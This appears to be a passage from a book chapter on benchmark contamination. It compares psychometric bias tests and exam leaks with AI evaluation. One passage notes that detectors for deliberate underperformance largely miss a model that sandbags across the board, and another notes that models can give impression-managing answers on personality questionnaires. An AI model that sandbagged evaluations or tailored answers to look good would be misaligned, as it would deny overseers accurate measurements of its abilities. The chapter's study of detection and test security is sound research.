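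*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069.

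The website's operators replied that the study contained factual errors, and that private testing was not unfair because other developers could also submit more versions. But equal permission does not make the published scores accurate, and small developers may not be able to afford dozens of versions. Private testing is easier to defend if the final score uses only votes cast after the company has chosen its version, because the luck that helped that version win does not carry over to new votes. Even then, the company may still have chosen the version whose style most pleases voters, and new votes from the same website would not reveal that.

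An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model, adapted for conversation, reached second place in the ranking in April 2025. The downloadable version entered in 32nd place.

Choosing which tests to report works the same way as choosing versions. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that developers can report only the tasks a model does well on, and that nobody supervises AI tests the way invigilators supervise an important exam. They add that benchmark makers can distort comparisons too. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, contains only questions that several chosen models had failed. A new model of equal ability would probably score higher on them than the models used for the selection, because nobody had removed the questions it could answer.

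Readers could allow for some of this if developers said how much of a benchmark was in their training data. According to *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), an analysis of 30 prominent language models in October 2024 found this information for only nine.

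## Finding the questions that favour prior exposure

An audit test can show that a total score is too high, but to repair a test, its makers also need to know which questions inflate the score. Psychologists first looked for unfair questions by reading them, and later by comparing how different groups answered. Researchers make similar comparisons when they suspect that a language model has already been exposed to a benchmark. Comparisons of either kind work less well when prior exposure has helped with every question.

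### From reading questions to counting answers

Some questions look unfair at a glance. An American college admissions test once asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "runner" and "marathon". The answer was "oarsman" and "regatta", which is easier for people who are familiar with rowing. In 1980 a federal judge in Chicago, John Grady, had to decide whether intelligence tests discriminated against Black children. He read the questions on three tests, found fewer than ten suspect, and let the schools keep using the tests.

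Reading the questions turned out to be a poor way to find unfair ones. Critics often singled out a question that asked what a child should do if a much smaller child starts a fight. They expected Black children to lose marks on it because the approved answer was not to hit back. In 1979 Frank Miele checked children's answers and found that, relative to the rest of the test, the question was slightly easier for Black children than for white children. A year later Jonathan Sandoval and Mary Miille asked 100 Black, Mexican American and white judges which questions minority children would find harder. The judges could not identify them accurately, whatever their background.

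Simply counting right answers doesn't settle the matter either. If 62% of one group and 48% of another get a question right, the question may be unfair or the first group may be better at the subject. Psychologists therefore look for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is easier for one group than for another among test takers of equal ability:

P(correct | ability, group) ≠ P(correct | ability)

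This is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. In practice, researchers usually use the total score on the same test as a proxy for ability.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The most widely used check of this kind comes from medical statistics. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, where a researcher might compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test questions, comparing groups of test-takers with the same total score instead of the same age.

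Suppose that 300 pupils from Ben's school, where everyone practises matrix puzzles, and 300 from Ana's school, where nobody does, take the same test. To check one item, the examiner first sorts the pupils by total score, here into three levels. The examiner then counts how many pupils from each school got the item right and wrong at each level, which gives a two-by-two table for each level. The counts below are invented.

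| Total score | Ben's school: right, wrong | Ana's school: right, wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32, 48 | 24, 96 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 2.25 |
| High | 96, 24 | 48, 32 | 2.67 |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Among low scorers, the odds are 32 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.67 at Ben's school and 24 ÷ 96 = 0.25 at Ana's. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean the item was equally hard for low scorers at both schools.

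The last step is to combine the levels into one ratio:

α = Σ(a·d ÷ n) ÷ Σ(b·c ÷ n)

Here a and b are the right and wrong answers at Ben's school, c and d are those at Ana's, and n is the number of pupils at the level, which is 200 each time. The sums are

(32 × 96 + 60 × 60 + 96 × 32) ÷ 200 = 48.72

(48 × 24 + 40 × 40 + 24 × 48) ÷ 200 = 19.52

so α is 48.72 ÷ 19.52, or about 2.5. Among pupils with similar totals, those at Ben's school have two and a half times the odds of getting this item right.

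Overall, 63% of Ben's school and 37% of Ana's got the item right, a gap of 25 points. At each score level the gap is 20 points, so most of it remains after matching. On another item, both schools might have 30%, 50% and 70% of pupils answering correctly at the three levels. Ben's school would still lead 53% to 47% overall, because more of its pupils have high totals, but the odds ratio would be 1 and there would be no DIF.

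The testing organisation ETS converts the ratio to a scale called delta by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The item above gets −2.15. Briggs explains in *Differential Item Functioning* that values within 1 point of zero are negligible (level A), those between 1 and 1.5 points from zero are moderate (B), and those further away are large (C). ETS avoids level C items unless experts can justify them. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, an item must also pass a check that its result is unlikely to be due to chance, and this item passes with 600 pupils.

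Briggs applies the procedure to a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. On one item, 28% of the boys and 16% of the girls answered correctly, and delta was −1.45, close to level C. On another, the boys led by 8 percentage points, but after matching delta was a negligible −0.51. Three of the 31 items reached level B, and one of those favoured girls. Without matching, an examiner might have rejected several items because they reflected a difference in mathematics scores that ran through the whole test.

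### Why experts cannot explain the flagged questions

After an item is flagged, someone must still decide whether the difference is unfair. *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias* (Hope, Adamson and colleagues, 2018) checked 2,773 questions from a British examination for doctors, using 13,694 sittings, for differences between men and women and between white and non-white graduates. Only eight questions showed a medium or large effect. Ten clinicians examined these, knowing that something was wrong with each question but not which group it favoured. None could suggest a convincing explanation for any of them.

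Some of those flags may have been due to chance. Hope and colleagues ran 5,546 comparisons, and none of the results met the strictest standard for that many comparisons. But 217 passed a looser threshold that about 55 would pass by chance, so some of the differences were probably real, though nearly all of those were tiny. The clinicians also had an easier task than the judges in 1980, who had to find the unfair questions for themselves.

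*Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* reports that low agreement between expert judgement and statistical results is typical of educational research. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) offers a possible reason. It trained language models on 42,180 school test items to predict which would show DIF, then identified the words behind the predictions. Many of the words belonged to small topics that the test makers had included on purpose. A reviewer looking for culturally specific content, such as a regatta, will find nothing wrong with an item like that, because the difference arises from one group having learned the topic better. Whether the item is unfair then depends on whether the topic belongs in the test.

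### When every item favours the same group

The main weakness of DIF analysis is that it uses the test to check its own items. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both scored 72, although Ana's ability was 12 points higher. The procedure would treat them as equally able. If Ben's preparation had helped equally with every item, they would also have the same chance of success on each one, so the examiner would find no DIF in a test that favoured Ben throughout.

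The matching score includes any advantage that all the items share, so the procedure can detect only an advantage that is larger on some items than on others. If preparation helped with most of the items, the few it did not help with could appear to favour Ana's school. Examiners can remove flagged items from the total and match again, or match on items they have reason to trust. But as Briggs points out, if all the items are biased, no score from the test itself can separate bias from a real difference in ability.

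This matters for an old dispute about the test scores of Black and white Americans. In *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), Arthur Jensen concluded that standard tests measured the same thing in all English speakers born in the United States. Two of his main arguments were that the items came in the same order of difficulty for both groups and that the tests predicted success at school and work in both. The book left aside whether the difference in average scores was genetic or environmental.

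The order of difficulty is good evidence that a few questions like the one about the regatta did not explain the gap. It is much weaker evidence against a disadvantage spread evenly over the test, which would make every item harder and leave the order unchanged. Jensen also argued that if culture caused the gap, it should have been smaller on tests with little cultural content, and it was not. But that assumes shape puzzles depend less on culture than words do, which the studies of block designs and drawing make doubtful. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard accepted that bias could not explain away the gap, but denied that Jensen had shown there was no bias.

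Jelte Wicherts and colleagues came to a very different conclusion about Raven's matrices in Africa. Their review found little support for invariance between African and Western samples. According to Gonthier, it also found that African scores were less closely related to the common factor *g* and to other tests of similar abilities, and that the items did not seem to measure a single ability. We therefore can't assume that a score of 30 means the same thing in an African sample as in a Western one.

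The two conclusions are compatible, since people who grew up in one country with one language have far more in common than people on different continents. The African review also used evidence that an item analysis lacks. If a disadvantage affects every matrix equally, comparing the matrices with one another won't reveal it, but comparing matrix scores with scores on other tests may. That second comparison can also fail if everyone in a group loses the same number of points, because a constant loss doesn't change a correlation.

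### Searching for the questions in the training data

Unlike people, language models can't reliably say whether they have seen a test before, so researchers look for other evidence. Developers can search the training data for sequences of words from the test, but outsiders usually have to search the internet instead.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for the start of 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of its 57 subjects, and collected extracts from the top five results for each. They counted a question as contaminated if the extracts contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this test, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. Philosophy had the highest rate, at 66.7%, but this was only six of nine questions.

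M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points. They did not measure this by comparing the models' answers on flagged and unflagged questions. They multiplied accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, which for science and mathematics gives

0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 points. The factor of 0.4 is fixed in advance, so the formula would give the same estimate even if the models had never read any of the pages. The 13.8% is a reasonable rough measure of how much of MMLU is easy to find online, but it says little about what any model learned from it.

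### Whether a model prefers the published order

In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test that needs no access to the training data. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in some arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order about the same probability as any other, while a model trained on it may have learned which question follows which.

A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole file. The tester calculates this for the published order and for many random ones. With 99 shuffled versions, an unexposed model would give the published order the highest probability only one time in 100, so chance is an unlikely explanation when this happens. Oren and colleagues made the test more sensitive by dividing the file into sections, shuffling within each and combining the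 results.

To see how well the test worked, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on ordinary text with ten test sets inserted. The test detected the sets inserted ten or more times and missed those inserted once. When they applied it to well-known public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination.

A positive result is unusually convincing because its risk of false alarm is known and it does not depend on how hard the questions are. But the published order must be arbitrary, since even a model that has never seen the questions might assign a higher probability to an order that runs from easy to hard. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the questions. If the model learned them separately, from forum posts or a shuffled copy, it is unlikely to assign a higher probability to the published order. The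 tester also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not release in full.

Other tests use the probabilities a model assigns to the words within a single question. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, while memorised text contains fewer. Weijia Shi and colleagues therefore take the least probable words in a passage, for example the lowest 20%, and average the logarithms of their probabilities. If this average is high, the passage was probably in the model's training data. But a plain sentence can score highly without having been in the training data, so the tester needs to compare the passage with similar text that definitely was not.

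It is hard to identify text that a model saw in training. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several detection methods on models with public training data, so they could check the answers. The methods mostly did little better than guessing. Some earlier successes seem to have come from comparing older passages in the training data with newer ones outside it, so the methods may have been detecting the date of the text.

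### Filling in the missing words

One way to find questions a model may have seen before is to hide part of each test item and ask the model to supply it. In their largest experiment, M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong answers to each of 513 questions, showed six models everything else, and asked for the missing text. Separately, they hid the longest word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model supplied at least half of the words in the wrong answer or the exact word missing from the question. This flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions per model.

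This does not show that the models had memorised nearly three-quarters of MMLU. M and Karmakar compare the results with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, which almost never succeeds. But a reader who knows the subject can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Wrong answers can be predictable too. Some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true or false and list the four possible combinations, so anyone who sees three options can write the fourth. A fairer comparison would use new questions in the same style that no model could have seen. The models reproduced the hidden wrong answer exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is more suspicious, though some of those matches must also be guesses.

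In a third experiment, they reworded 100 other MMLU questions. One version of each question described a key person or thing without naming it, and accuracy on these versions was 7.0 percentage points lower on average than on the originals. The drop was 14.6 points for two of the models, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Identifying something from a description is an extra step, so the new versions may simply be harder, and there was no human comparison group to measure how much harder. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the average drop is 11.5 points when calculated by subject instead of by model.

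M and Karmakar believe their three experiments support each other because the largest drops, in law and ethics, were in heavily contaminated subjects. But neither of the two subjects they used for law and ethics is among the 15 with the most flagged questions in their own web search. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to guessing, although its developer had reported about 91% on MMLU. It also never supplied a hidden word exactly. M and Karmakar take this as a sign of a special kind of memory, but a fault in how their program read its replies seems more likely.

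Personality questionnaires raise a related problem, because researchers use them to describe the character of AI models. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait that each statement measures. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, they missed by 0.45 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. The best models missed by about 0.1.

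Neither result requires memory of the questionnaire. Anyone can see that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is about how outgoing they are, and can tick the box that makes them look outgoing. The evidence that models remember the wording is weaker on average. When asked to write out an item from its number, they produced text no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait. But GPT-5's versions were much closer to the originals, and it supplied the missing key word in 79% of items, against an average of 39%.

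A model that knows what a statement measures can give the answer that makes a good impression, as a job applicant might. The result may then describe the character the model presents, regardless of how it behaves in other situations. Han and colleagues did not show that models adjust their answers without being asked to.

### Planting test items on purpose

All these detectors would be easier to judge if researchers knew what a model had seen. Some researchers have therefore trained their own models, deliberately adding test items to the data. If they choose the added items at random, the added and left-out items should be equally hard, so a difference in accuracy estimates the effect of seeing an item in training.

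Sebastian Bordt and colleagues used this design with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, adding some questions to the training text as many as 144 times. When the amount of other text was close to what researchers then considered ideal for the model's size, even modest contamination raised scores. With more than five times as much text, the models could forget even questions that had appeared 144 times. Leaked questions may therefore do little harm near the start of a long training run, when the model has more time to forget them than it does near the end.

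Larger models seem to gain more from leaked items. Muhammed Kocyigit and colleagues planted translation tests in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they planted both the original sentences and their translations, the larger model gained up to 30 points on a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches the reference, about two and a half times the smaller model's gain. Planting only the originals or only the translations had a smaller and less consistent effect.

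In these experiments, the planted questions may also teach the model how such questions work, which would help it with the left-out questions too. The difference in scores between the two sets would then show only the benefit of having seen particular items, not the benefit of practice with the format.

### DIF analysis for language models

In 2026 several groups applied statistics that psychologists use to analyse test items to AI benchmarks. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the Mantel-Haenszel procedure on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three levels by their estimated tendency to refuse, then compared the two companies' models within each level. Of 398 items, 13 were easier for one company's models than for the other's.

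When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of three types of item, most of these differences disappeared and one item remained flagged. One type asks for copyrighted text, such as the words of a book. A model can pass those items because it never memorised the text, even if it is no more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Two models can therefore reach the same total in different ways, and items may look biased because the total mixes different abilities. However, matching on the cybercrime items alone still left two of those flagged, and with so few models the analysis could easily miss small differences.

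In another comparison, closed models averaged 0.776 and openly available ones 0.507, yet the procedure flagged no items. The closed models may really refuse harmful requests more consistently, or their developers may have trained them on many requests like those in HarmBench, which would raise their scores on nearly every item. DIF analysis gives the same result in both cases.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared languages instead of developers. They gave more than 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks and looked for items that became unusually hard or easy compared with the English version. A model is often weaker in Swahili than in English, so they could not assume it was equally able in both. To put the English and translated versions on one scale, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least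 between languages. Particular items had shifted on that scale, so the changes were not simply an effect of the language as a whole. Some school mathematics items kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved through nearly the whole range.

An item could shift because of a poor translation, or because the models had seen the English original but not the Swahili version. The method does not distinguish between these causes. It would also miss a benefit shared by the English versions of all the items, because the items used to set the scale would have it too.

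Items with wrong answer keys are better for detecting prior exposure, because a strong solver should disagree with a wrong key, and a model that agrees with it may have learned the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched about 21,000 items for wrong keys by finding those on which better models were less likely to match the key. About 95% of their 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. On benchmarks that ask which of two or more answers is better, one model agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It had been trained on an unusually large collection of public comparisons, which may have included the test items, but its developers may also have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel say it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which happened.

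This trap works only if most strong models have not been exposed to the wrong key. If they had all learned it, they would agree with it, and the item would look normal. Detecting models that do badly on purpose has a similar limitation. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), statistics for spotting odd patterns of answers detect a model that fails selected questions, but largely miss one that underperforms across the board.

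Each of these methods needs something unexposed to compare with, and each loses it in a different way.

| Method | What it compares | When it finds nothing despite exposure |
|---|---|---|
| DIF analysis | One item with the rest of the test | All items benefit equally |
| Order test | The published order with random ones | The model learned the items separately |
| Least probable words | The item with text the model has not seen | The comparison text is just as familiar |
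| Missing words | The model's success with that of an unexposed solver | The comparison solver has seen the items too |
| Wrong answer keys | One model with other strong models | They have all learned the same key |
| Planted items | Added items with left-out ones | Both benefit from practice with the format |

Familiarity with a whole type of task is the hardest kind of exposure to find in this way, because it can raise a model's chances on every item, and most competing models may have it. A model could have practised on a million puzzles and still get a clean result from all six methods. Test makers can at least choose some items at random before publication and withhold them for comparison. A model that does better on the published items than on the withheld ones has probably seen the published ones.

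## Secret, fresh and machine-generated questions

Comparing scores on published and withheld questions works only while the withheld ones stay unseen. Test makers can keep questions secret, write new ones for each round of testing, or have a program generate more than anyone could memorise. All three protections weaken over time, because secret questions leak a little whenever someone answers them, new questions soon become old, and a program that generates test questions can also generate practice questions.

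### How Kaplan copied a secret test

A testing company can write a set of questions for a paper exam that everyone takes on the same day, then retire the set. A computerised test that runs nearly every day has to reuse questions, so the company keeps a large stock of them, called an item pool, and shows each person only part of it.

In November 1993 ETS introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use in admissions. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, so people who do well get harder questions. It needs about half as many questions as a paper test, and in principle no two people take the same test. But The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reports a warning from the coaching firm The Princeton Review that the students tested on a single day might together see much of the question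 pool.

A rival firm, Kaplan, showed that far fewer people would be enough. According to Motz (1997), the judge in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, 22 Kaplan employees took the test in the second half of 1994. Four took it in August, mainly to see what it was like. ETS then switched to another pool of questions, and the other 18 were tested on that pool between late October and early December. From what they remembered, Kaplan compiled about 200 questions that were still in use. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), in the Los Angeles Times, reports Kaplan's estimate that these were 70% to 80% of the total.

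That May, ETS had assured New York state senators that it used many pools at once, but it had used a single pool from the launch until October. In *ETS and Test Cheating*, FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, quotes court papers in which ETS staff had warned, a year before the launch, that groups might combine their memories. ETS now suspended the test for a week, cut the number of testing days and started rotating its pools. It also sued Kaplan for copying the questions. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 to settle. Kaplan had a commercial interest in embarrassing ETS, but ETS's president later conceded under oath that one or two people with good memories could have given the next candidate a substantial advantage.

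### Limiting how often each question appears

Questions in an adaptive test overlap so much because the program always looks for the one that will reveal most about the person's ability, and a few excellent questions keep winning. In 1985 Sympson and Hetter proposed a way to ration them, which Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, describes. It works like this:

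1. The examiner sets a limit, r, on the share of people who may see any one question, for example 20%.
2. A computer simulates thousands of tests and records how often the program picks each question.
3. Each question gets a number k, which is r divided by the share of tests in which the program picked it. If that share is already below the limit, k is 1.
4. In the real test, whenever the program picks a question, it also draws a random number between 0 and 1. It shows the question only if the number is below k. Otherwise it sets the question aside and picks the next best.

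Suppose the program picks question A in 50% of simulated tests and question B in 15%. With a limit of 20%, k for A is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so A appears in 20% of tests. In the other 30% where the program picked A, it has to use a different question. If it always uses B, B's share rises to 45%, and B now needs a k of about 0.44. The examiner therefore repeats the simulation until no question exceeds the limit. This makes the test slightly less precise, because people often get the second-best question.

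The limit applies to test takers as a whole, so it doesn't stop a question from appearing too often among people of similar ability. Kelly cites a simulation in which a very hard question appeared in 20% of tests overall but in nearly all the tests of the most able test takers, who could still tell one another what to expect. Later versions of the rule set a separate limit for each level of ability, and by 1999 ETS was using one of them for the GRE.

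No such limit can stop an organised group. If each person remembers a fraction m of the questions they see, the chance that at least one of n people brings back a particular question is

1 − (1 − r·m)ⁿ

If each question can be shown to at most 20% of test-takers, 18 people who each remember a quarter of what they see have about a 60% chance of recovering a typical question shown at that limit. Lowering the limit to 5% cuts the chance to 20%, but a group of 200 would still have a 92% chance.

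The internet soon let much larger groups share questions. In 2002 ETS found that test takers had been posting remembered GRE questions on Chinese and Korean websites. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that average scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS compared 40 countries and, according to CBS News, found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. That is good evidence that the leak caused the rise, but it could not show which candidates had cheated. Universities stopped believing the scores, which hurt honest applicants, and ETS went back to paper tests in those places.

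### Public, semi-private and private sets

AI benchmark questions can leak even if nobody memorises them, because testing a commercial model usually involves sending each question over the internet to the company's computers, and the company could keep a copy. The company does not receive the answers, but its staff or another model may be able to work them out. ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games without instructions, therefore has three sets.

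| Set | Games | Who may have seen them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Showing how the games work |
| Semi-private | 55 | The ARC Prize Foundation and the companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The Foundation and a few partners | The prize competition |

The public set is useless for measurement, as the Foundation showed by releasing a program that scores 100% on it by replaying people's moves. The Foundation keeps the safest set away from outside interfaces, so it cannot use that set to test the commercial models that most people want to know about. It tests those models on the semi-private set, which becomes a little less secret with each test. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for the 120 semi-private tasks of the previous version.

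The Foundation followed the advice of Chollet and colleagues to make hidden tasks different in kind from public ones. It made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 harder and gave them mostly different mechanics. By its own count, ARC-AGI-3 also has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

This choice means that comparing scores on the published and hidden games can't reveal exposure, because a lower score on the hidden games may only mean that they are harder. The Foundation accepts this because it never reports scores on the published games. But it also wants to rank only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, and it has no sure way to tell from a score whether a company has trained its model on similar games.

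Benchmark makers who put questions online often add a canary string, a long random code, to every file, with a request to leave the file out of training data. A developer who wants to comply can search for the code and delete whatever contains it. If a finished model can complete the code from its first few characters, its training data probably included some marked text.

Marker strings work only if developers choose to filter for them and do so carefully. They also protect only the copies that carry them, so a forum post that quotes a question without the marker will pass the filter. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark whose files carried such a marker, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Password-protected files are safer because web crawlers can't read them, although anyone with the password can still repost the contents.

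### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Students who took the first computerised GRE could not see their marked tests, The Dartmouth reported, so they could not challenge a wrong answer key. New York had a law that made testing companies disclose questions after use. FairTest's *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* describes a campaign to make the law clearly cover adaptive tests, partly because the Kaplan episode had shown that a small, well-organised group could get the questions anyway. Disclosure would at least have given everyone the same chance to see them.

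FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, raised the question of trust in AI evaluations. The research group Epoch AI built it with money from OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, access could help a company in other ways, such as choosing between versions of a model.

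The withheld problems can be used to look for signs of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives results for the 48 unpublished problems in the hardest part of the benchmark, 28 of which OpenAI could see with their solutions. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). If access had helped, the model should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI could see. But eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the withheld problems may have been easier.

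The benchmark's other weakness was its error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking hardly changed but all their scores rose. The old scores had therefore understated the models' mathematical ability, and outsiders could not have found the errors because they could not read the problems.

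### Questions newer than the model

A question written after a model finished training cannot have been in its training data. Dated benchmarks record when each question appeared and score a model on those that appeared after its training. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests. LiveBench, by Colin White and colleagues, takes material from recent mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers, and regularly replaces its questions. MathArena, run by a group at ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place.

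Dates also let evaluators check whether a model's scores drop on newer problems. LiveCodeBench showed that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from the website LeetCode published after August 2023, around the time of the model's release. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its training data ended. Harder problems could explain one drop, but not why each model got worse at a different date that matched its own training.

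The MathArena group compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American maths competition for strong school pupils, and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems, which had been online for a year, than expected from their 2025 results. But the best models also did well on new and harder competitions, so exposure explained only part of their success.

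New questions can still repeat old ideas. The first problem of the 2025 AIME asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. In ordinary notation, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

b + 7 must divide 56. Only b = 21 and b = 49 are large enough, and their sum is 70. Soon after the competition, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found that someone had asked on the website Quora, well before, in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The competition's authors may never have seen that page. School mathematics has a limited number of neat tricks, and authors keep rediscovering them. A model that has read the earlier discussion has an advantage that no check of dates will reveal.

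LiveBench was first described as "contamination-free" and later as "contamination-limited", much as Cattell's test went from "culture-free" to "culture-fair". Fresh tests also tend to be small. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the score of a model that would solve 80% of such problems typically varies by about √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points, depending on which problems come up. Running the model several times on the same 30 problems does not remove this uncertainty.

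### How SWE-bench Verified went stale

A benchmark that doesn't change becomes less fresh as developers train new models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix, which counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, and companies have since trained models on public code that includes the same projects with the bugs already fixed.

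OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark, one of which is that its tests reject correct work. Software engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. One test required a function called get_annotation, although the task description did not mention that name. If those 82 or so tasks are effectively impossible, a model with no inside knowledge can reach only about 84% on the full set of 500. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

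OpenAI's other reason was that models had already seen the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that was not in the task description, and the model's reasoning included the detail that this setting was added around version 4.1 of the software. Having seen a task therefore helps more when its tests are faulty, because a model that remembers the published fix can also meet the unstated requirements.

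To check more widely for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, but the comment was in the project's code before the repair, so the model could have learned it without seeing the task. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID number and described the fault, the repair and the line numbers, which is hard to explain without exposure to the task or the repair. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so its evidence shows that exposure happened but not how many points it added to the models' scores.

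OpenAI's suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not last either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that an audit later found about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private. That would reduce exposure, but outsiders would again have to trust whoever holds the tasks.

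### Problems that nobody has solved

A question stays fresh as long as nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The questions can be public because there is no answer key to leak. A related test, First Proof, used research questions that were not in the models' training data, and mathematicians graded the answers. Nature describes it as the first test to combine these features.

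An unsolved problem can be used only until someone solves it, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems loses a problem with every solution. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check answers, which helps pay for new problems. It promises everyone access on equal terms, which avoids repeating the arrangement with OpenAI. Nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so a model's failure is difficult to interpret. Success doesn't prove that the reasoning was new either, because the solution may follow from a method in an old paper that the model has read and mathematicians have overlooked.

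### Building matrices from rules

If new questions were easy enough to produce, nobody would need to protect them. In 1998 the psychologist Susan Embretson showed how to produce matrix puzzles to order. She started from Patricia Carpenter's analysis of how people solve matrices and treated each puzzle as a set of rules plus a set of drawings. Changing the rules changes the puzzle's difficulty, while changing only the drawings should leave it nearly the same.

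Each rule has a level from 1, for a feature that stays the same along a row, to 5, for the most abstract kind of rule. A feature that increases in equal steps is at level 2, and a feature with three values that each appear once per row is at level 4. The sum of the levels roughly measures how much a solver has to work out and remember.

| Version | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | One shape throughout each row (1); one more dot at each step (2) | 3 |
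| Original | Each shape once per row (4); one more dot at each step (2) | 6 |
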